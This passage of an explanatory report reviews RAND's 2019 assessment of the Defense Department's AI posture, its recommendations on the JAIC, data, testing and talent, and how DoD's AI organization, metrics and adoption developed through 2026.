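| Organization | S-1: Give DoD's AI bodies authority and resources that match the mission of scaling AI | T-1: A five-year plan for the JAIC, with baselines and metrics<br>T-2: The same for each service's central AI organization<br>T-3: An annual or biannual review, led by the JAIC, of all DoD investments in AI<br>T-4: An annual or biannual JAIC workshop on DoD's AI programs |
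| Advancement and adoption | S-2: Advance the science and practice of VVT&E with industry and universities | T-5: Money for VVT&E in the budget of every AI project<br>T-6: Stronger links between researchers, developers and operators |
| Innovation and data | S-3: Treat data as a critical resource, and collect, curate and share more of it while protecting it | T-7: Release of selected DoD data sets to AI researchers |
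| Talent | S-4: Make it easier for people to move in and out of DoD, with an appropriate level of openness | None |

Perhaps the most consequential advice, part of T-1, was that the JAIC should spend its first five years spreading enterprise AI and building the infrastructure and habits that combat systems would need later. The team acknowledged that this goal was less exciting than AI for combat, but thought it more likely to succeed. It would also have been hard to win support for the idea inside DoD. Two interviewees said that senior military leaders were pressing them to work only on operational AI.

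The team wanted the JAIC to coordinate a national effort on testing and keep Congress informed. DARPA and the services' laboratories would work on the underlying science, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would work on standards. Setting aside money for testing in every project would force developers to think about it from the start. For recommendation T-6, the team suggested groups of users to advise on enterprise systems and a unit in each service to try out prototypes of other kinds of systems.

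DoD's career paths are long and fixed, but AI specialists expected to change roles or employers every two to four years. The report therefore advises DoD to let them come and go rather than try to keep them for life. The openness it calls for would also help with recruiting, because it is hard to attract people with a mission they cannot talk about. Releasing data sets would likewise draw in outside researchers, and the data need not concern critical missions.

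Much of this advice is sensible but incomplete. The team criticized DoD for having no metrics but left the JAIC to devise them, suggesting only that they cover adoption, impact, infrastructure and talent as well as technology. The team also did not say how much of a project's budget should go to testing.

### Two ways to govern AI in DoD

For S-1, the team offered two options. One was to strengthen the JAIC by giving it more visibility and authority, including power over the armed services' budgets and workforces. The argument for this option is that if DoD wants one center to change the whole department, the center needs the means to do so.

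Tarraf and colleagues raised the main objection to a stronger JAIC themselves. In February 2018, a reform had split up the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, a powerful post in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Congress wanted to weaken the central office's power over the services and return much of the authority for buying equipment to them. Strengthening the JAIC would go against that decision less than two years later, and would probably need the support of the same Congress.

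The alternative was to leave most power with the services and organize it better. Each service would create or strengthen a central AI organization with authority of its own, and a JAIC council, chaired by the JAIC's director, would bring together one AI leader from each. DoD could do this without Congress. The director could not give council members orders, so if a service refused to cooperate, the director would have to persuade the Deputy Secretary of Defense to use that office's authority.

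Under either option, the director would speak at least once a year to the Deputy's Management Action Group, where DoD's top civilian and military leaders discuss major resource decisions. This would matter much more under the council option, because the director would have little other leverage, so a busy or uninterested Deputy Secretary could leave the JAIC almost as weak as before.

The team did not choose between the options and said that others might work. It also described a more modest role for the JAIC, in which the center would set policy and standards and spread good practice, but it thought progress would then be slower. The team did not expect the JAIC to be permanent. If AI spread successfully, the services would eventually have the skills themselves and DoD might close the center, though probably not for ten years or more.

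### How the advice answers Section 238(e)

The chapters on technology and posture provide the review requested in element (A) of the clause, and the 11 recommendations respond to the other four elements. Most of them fall under element (B), which covers organization, talent and the use of research. Recommendations S-3 and T-7 address the data sharing in element (C), but the team proposed no specific data standards and did not mention data for research on human-machine teams.

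The report covers elements (D) and (E) much more briefly. No recommendation is mainly about working with other agencies, although the discussion of testing includes a role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The report has no list of proposed laws. Its clearest suggestion for legislation is the option of strengthening the JAIC, for which the team drafted no legal text.

### Tarraf's public statements

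Some of Tarraf's own comments were blunter than the report. In a RAND press release quoted by MeriTalk, she said that deep-learning approaches were "brittle and artisanal" and "not ready yet for prime time in safety-critical systems". FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report* applied the second remark to "many AI applications", but she was talking about deep learning and had just pointed out that AI includes many other technologies.

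She also said that the JAIC did not have "the authorities or resources" for its mission. The team was more careful about money in the report, where it criticized the center's lack of a long-term funding commitment but said it had no basis for judging whether the amount was too small. FedScoop reported that the JAIC's budget had started at $93 million and that DoD had requested $268 million for fiscal year 2020, so the center was at least growing quickly. ExecutiveGov quoted Tarraf linking deep learning's need for large labeled data sets to the culture change that DoD would have to make.

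In the later interview with the CDA Institute, probably in 2020, Tarraf repeated the team's timelines and explained why a program's victory at Go is weak evidence of how AI would perform in war. Go has two players who take turns and can both see the whole board, conditions that don't hold on a battlefield. She also pointed to self-driving cars. By her estimate, companies and governments had spent between $16 billion and $80 billion on them in 16 years. The cars still worked only in narrow conditions, even though civilian engineers can usually rely on maps and satellite navigation that an army may not have.

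She thought better technology would not be enough. Engineers and operators would have to trust the systems, and the armed forces would have to change how they work instead of simply replacing people with machines at each step. She described a wargame in which some players used robotic vehicles to lure the enemy out, which they would never have done with soldiers inside. She also wondered what skills a military unit would need to watch its automated systems in battle and shut them down if necessary. In finance, the people who design automated trading systems are usually there to do this.

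## The report among other 2019 defense AI documents, and what followed to 2026

RAND's report came out at the end of 2019, after DoD, the armed services and two outside bodies had issued strategies and advice on military AI that year. Tarraf and colleagues knew of these documents but worked largely independently of them. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which checks federal agencies for Congress, traces the origins of DoD's own strategies.

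| Document, 2019 | Who asked for it | Who wrote it | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary of DoD's AI strategy, February | Congress, in Section 238 | DoD's Chief Information Officer | What does DoD want to do with AI? |
| Software acquisition study, May 3 | Congress, in the fiscal year 2018 NDAA | DIB | How can DoD build and buy software faster? |
| Air Force AI annex | Deputy Secretary of Defense, September 2018 | Air Force | How will the Air Force carry out DoD's strategy? |
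| AI ethics principles, October 31 | DoD, July 2018 | DIB | What principles should guide DoD's use of AI? |
| Workforce paper, October 31 | Apparently the DIB itself | DIB | How can DoD prepare its people and offices for AI? |
| Interim report, November 4 | Congress, in Section 1051 | NSCAI | What must the United States do to lead in AI for national security? |
| RAND report, December 17 | JAIC, "in the spirit of" Section 238(e) | RAND | How ready is DoD to use AI at scale? |

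The origin of DoD's strategy is less clear than it appears in the table. GAO treats Section 238 as the law that required the strategy, but also reports that DoD issued the classified version before it established the JAIC in June 2018. Congress did not pass the law until later that summer. DoD may have used an existing plan to meet the new requirement. The Deputy Secretary's order for annexes also covered the Army. RAND discussed an Army strategy in its 2019 report, but the one GAO lists dates from 2020.

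DoD and the services described what they intended to do in the strategy and the annexes. The Defense Innovation Board (DIB) and the NSCAI advised on what DoD or the country should do. RAND checked from outside whether DoD had the people, data and authority to carry out its own strategy. The DIB came closest to the same question in its workforce paper, *Campaign for an AI Ready Force*, where "AI Readiness" means much the same as RAND's "posture". But the board only proposed that teams assess readiness, office by office, in four to six weeks.

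The DIB wanted the JAIC to develop a readiness scorecard and run an online hub for lessons learned, but let the services choose their own pilot projects and review them after six months. It saw "no top-down, linear approach" to the problem. RAND preferred five-year plans with baselines and metrics, and either a stronger JAIC or a council led by the JAIC's director. The DIB's approach suits a technology that changes quickly, but it would have left nobody able to stop a service from acting independently, which was the weakness RAND had found in the JAIC.

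RAND and the DIB both expected DoD to have trouble hiring AI specialists. The DIB put more weight on training the people DoD already had, and recommended AI education at every level and a senior manager for the AI workforce. RAND's only recommendation on talent was about letting people move in and out of DoD. The NSCAI, working with the DIB and the JAIC, had sorted AI workers into types, from experts who lead development to ordinary users, but left departments to decide how many of each they needed.

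The DIB and RAND differed most on testing. RAND considered testing AI an unsolved scientific problem, while the DIB thought technology would "likely not be the hardest challenge" and expected more trouble from people and organization. Yet the DIB advised the services to start with mature AI in low-risk settings, which is close to RAND's advice to start with enterprise AI. The two approaches conflict only when DoD moves on to weapons, where the DIB's "learn by doing" is dangerous without reliable tests.

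### DoD's response and the question of credit

Dana Deasy, the Chief Information Officer, said DoD would "take this assessment along with other recent reports" from the NSCAI and the DIB to find a way forward, according to MeriTalk. The statement was polite but did not commit DoD to any of the 11 recommendations. Deasy was in an odd position because his own office had developed the strategy that RAND criticized.

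Arlo Abrahamson, a JAIC spokesman, told MeriTalk that DoD had "not been standing still" since RAND began work. He said DoD and Congress had reached some of the same conclusions, and he mentioned legislation already enacted or proposed. If so, later changes that match RAND's advice did not necessarily result from it.

No official document is known to credit RAND with any of the later changes. Official accounts give other origins for the ones that most resemble its advice:

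| Later change | RAND advice it resembles | Origin in official accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DoD data strategy, 2020 | S-3, on data as a critical resource | DoD's 2018 defense strategy and 2019 digital strategy |
| JAIC director reports to the Deputy Secretary, 2021 | S-1, on authority | Congress, in Section 232 of the fiscal year 2021 NDAA |
| Inventory of AI projects, 2021 | T-3, on reviews of investments | Congress, in a statement on the 2021 appropriations act |
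| Responsible AI plan, 2022 | S-2, on testing | Deputy Secretary's memorandum of May 2021, building on DoD's ethics principles |
| Process for measuring progress, 2023–24 | T-1, on metrics | GAO's 2022 audit |

RAND may still have had some informal influence, since its report had been public for a year when Congress enacted Section 232. The DIB's ethics work had a more visible effect, because the Secretary of Defense adopted AI principles in February 2020, less than four months after the board voted on its proposals. There is no known public account of whether DoD funded testing in every AI project (T-5).

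### From the JAIC to the Super Intelligence Office

Section 232 gave the JAIC's director a direct line to the Deputy Secretary for two years. Section 808 of the same act let the director award up to $75 million in new contracts through fiscal year 2025. These provisions fell well short of RAND's stronger option because neither gave the director power over the services' budgets or workforces. The center's own budget had also grown, from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $278.2 million in 2021, according to GAO.

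In December 2021, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which combined the JAIC with DoD's data and digital-services offices. The CDAO also reported to the Deputy Secretary, and DoD closed the JAIC in 2022. RAND had thought the center might close after a decade or more, but DoD replaced it with a larger central office after only four years.

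Responsibilities remained unsettled despite the higher rank. In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the CDAO's role was still unclear to other parts of DoD because key policy documents had remained in draft. DoD issued a charter for the CDAO that month. But GAO recommended in 2022 that DoD define the services' roles in joint AI work, and it still lists that recommendation as open. In August 2026 officials expected to complete it by April 2027, more than seven years after RAND raised the problem.

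By then the office had also lost its direct reporting line. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes how Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in August 2025, "an effective demotion". Feinberg wrote in his memorandum that the move would bring research and deployment closer together and speed up delivery. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had commissioned the RAND study, thought it signaled to the armed forces that AI "isn't a priority".

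The Congressional Research Service pointed to the Defense Innovation Unit, which had once reported to the same Under Secretary. Senior officials reportedly said the arrangement had weakened the unit, and Congress made the unit's director report to the Secretary instead. But in May 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael told a House subcommittee that this unit too had come under his office, according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*.

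The demotion has not slowed adoption so far, though Shanahan's worry was reasonable. DoD's use of AI rose sharply within months of the move, and in January 2026 the Secretary of Defense issued a strategy calling for an "AI first" force. Strong support from the Secretary may matter more than the office's rank within the department, although a later Secretary could withdraw that support.

According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, the office leads DoD's adoption of AI, has the main responsibility for AI policy, and provides training and other services. The military services and agencies supply the staff and money to put its responsible-AI policy into effect. The office's role resembles the more modest one that RAND described for the JAIC, in that a central body sets policy and others carry it out, but the office also runs some of DoD's largest AI systems.

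In November 2026 DoD renamed it the Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) traces the name to a September executive order telling agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The order did not change the technology or the existing rules on AI. The office's programs continue, but its website now names only its head, Cameron Stanley, and the principal deputy. DoD spokespeople would not confirm who manages the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for commanders.

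### Metrics, people and testing

RAND's complaint about missing metrics still applied in 2022. GAO examined nine AI-related DoD strategies and plans that year and found that only one fully covered activities, milestones and performance measures. None fully described the resources it needed or the risks. An Army official said that performance measures are not typical of an Army strategy document, and Marine Corps officials thought their AI work was too immature to measure.

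DoD issued a new strategy in November 2023 and implementation guidance in 2024. GAO then closed its recommendation on performance indicators because DoD had set up a process for choosing and reviewing them, though this does not show that DoD has measured its progress. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General was still asking the CDAO to complete and publish an implementation plan for the strategy.

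DoD got better at listing its AI work. The JAIC's April 2021 inventory contained 685 budget accounts with AI-related activities, only 135 of which had appeared in DoD's information-technology budget submission. The inventory left out classified work and activities paid for with operations and maintenance funds, and gave no total for AI spending. By February 2026 DoD was reporting 378 uses of AI, a figure that can't be compared with the 685 because the inventory counted budget accounts, not uses.

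A DoD steering group adopted a single definition of AI by March 2020, against RAND's advice. The RAND team had doubted that one would help DoD track its AI work, and those doubts were justified, at least at first. GAO surveyed 39 organizations in 2021 and found that they still had no consistent definition or method of tracking. In 2023 DoD tried again with a department-wide list of AI terms, as GAO had recommended.

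DoD's difficulty counting its AI specialists has lasted longest. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that DoD still could not fully identify its AI workforce, four years after RAND had found the same. DoD had defined AI work roles but had not marked them in its personnel records. It planned to mark them by September 2026 and finish the remaining steps by March 2027. As of GAO's last update, in September 2025, all three of GAO's recommendations remained open.

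DoD made more progress on education. It issued a strategy for AI training in 2020, but Congress had required one in the fiscal year 2020 NDAA, which the President signed three days after RAND published its report. The strategy is also closer to the DIB's advice than to RAND's.

DoD has done some of its testing work through its Responsible AI program, which aims to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that 29 of the program's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, and its working council had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO also surveyed ten DoD organizations about one use of AI each. In three cases, the respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output,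 according to *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Ten cases are too few to represent DoD, and an effort may be unfinished only because of paperwork. The vacancies are more worrying, because RAND warned that DoD needed better tests before it relied on AI in combat, and that use is growing.

### The 2019 forecasts in 2026

RAND's timelines, counted from December 2019, put wide use of enterprise AI before the end of 2024, mission-support AI from 2025 through 2029, and operational AI from 2030 onward. The forecast for enterprise AI was somewhat optimistic. In December 2023, Shanahan told senators that DoD continued to "struggle to scale AI projects" (*Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan*, 2023).

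Wide use came roughly a year late, through GenAI.mil, a secure platform that gives DoD staff access to leading commercial models. At the May 2026 hearing, according to Rev, Michael said 1.4 million of DoD's three million people had used it in its first five months. Before that, only 80,000, or less than 3 percent, had used AI.

The figure of 80,000 may leave out AI that users don't know is built into their office systems. The 1.4 million also includes many light users, since their 69 million prompts come to about 50 each. Still, AI use extends across the department, beyond a pilot. According to Fortune (2026), Michael said AI could cut the drafting of a report DoD owes Congress from 200 staff hours to five, though he offered this as an illustration, not a measured result.

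GenAI.mil also shows a weakness in RAND's account of the technology. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that all the recent advances depended on large labeled data sets and a great deal of computing power. Large language models, the kind of AI behind GenAI.mil, first learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of ordinary, unlabeled text. Developers then refine them using people's ratings and corrections. DoD could therefore adopt these models for office work without first labeling its own records, and one model can handle many tasks that would once have needed separate systems. This training approach already existed in 2019, but its importance was much harder to see then.

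The team was right about computing power, since DoD plans national computing centers that would each draw more than 100 megawatts. Labels still matter for recognizing objects in images, and Project Maven included a large effort to label drone video and overhead pictures. RAND's broader advice to collect and share more data has also held up, because even a general-purpose model cannot answer questions about a unit's supplies without access to the unit's records.

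Maven, RAND's example of mission-support AI, supports the forecast for that category. It has grown from a tool for searching drone video into the Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of intelligence and helps commanders plan strikes. Every combatant command uses the system. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) says that it has more than 50,000 users and that, together with a companion data platform, it helped US forces strike about 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, a 2026 campaign in which Iran retaliated with drones and missiles.

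These figures come from the head of the office that runs Maven, and they cover speed and volume but not error rates. Stanley attributes Maven's success partly to engineers who worked beside its users. RAND recommended this practice in T-6, but Stanley traces it to Project Maven, which began in 2017.

The forecast for mission-support AI extends to the end of 2029, and Maven alone is not enough to show whether it is correct. Maven's growth also makes RAND's categories harder to separate, because software that helps choose and schedule targets during a war is close to operational AI. However, people still make the decisions, and the system has ample data and computing power.

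The forecast for operational AI is not due until after 2029, although wide use before then would prove it wrong. DoD is moving quickly toward such use. In May 2026 it was testing Swarm Forge, a program to develop semi-autonomous swarms, and paying for large numbers of cheap drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that autumn. Two months later, officials set deadlines for organizing it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).
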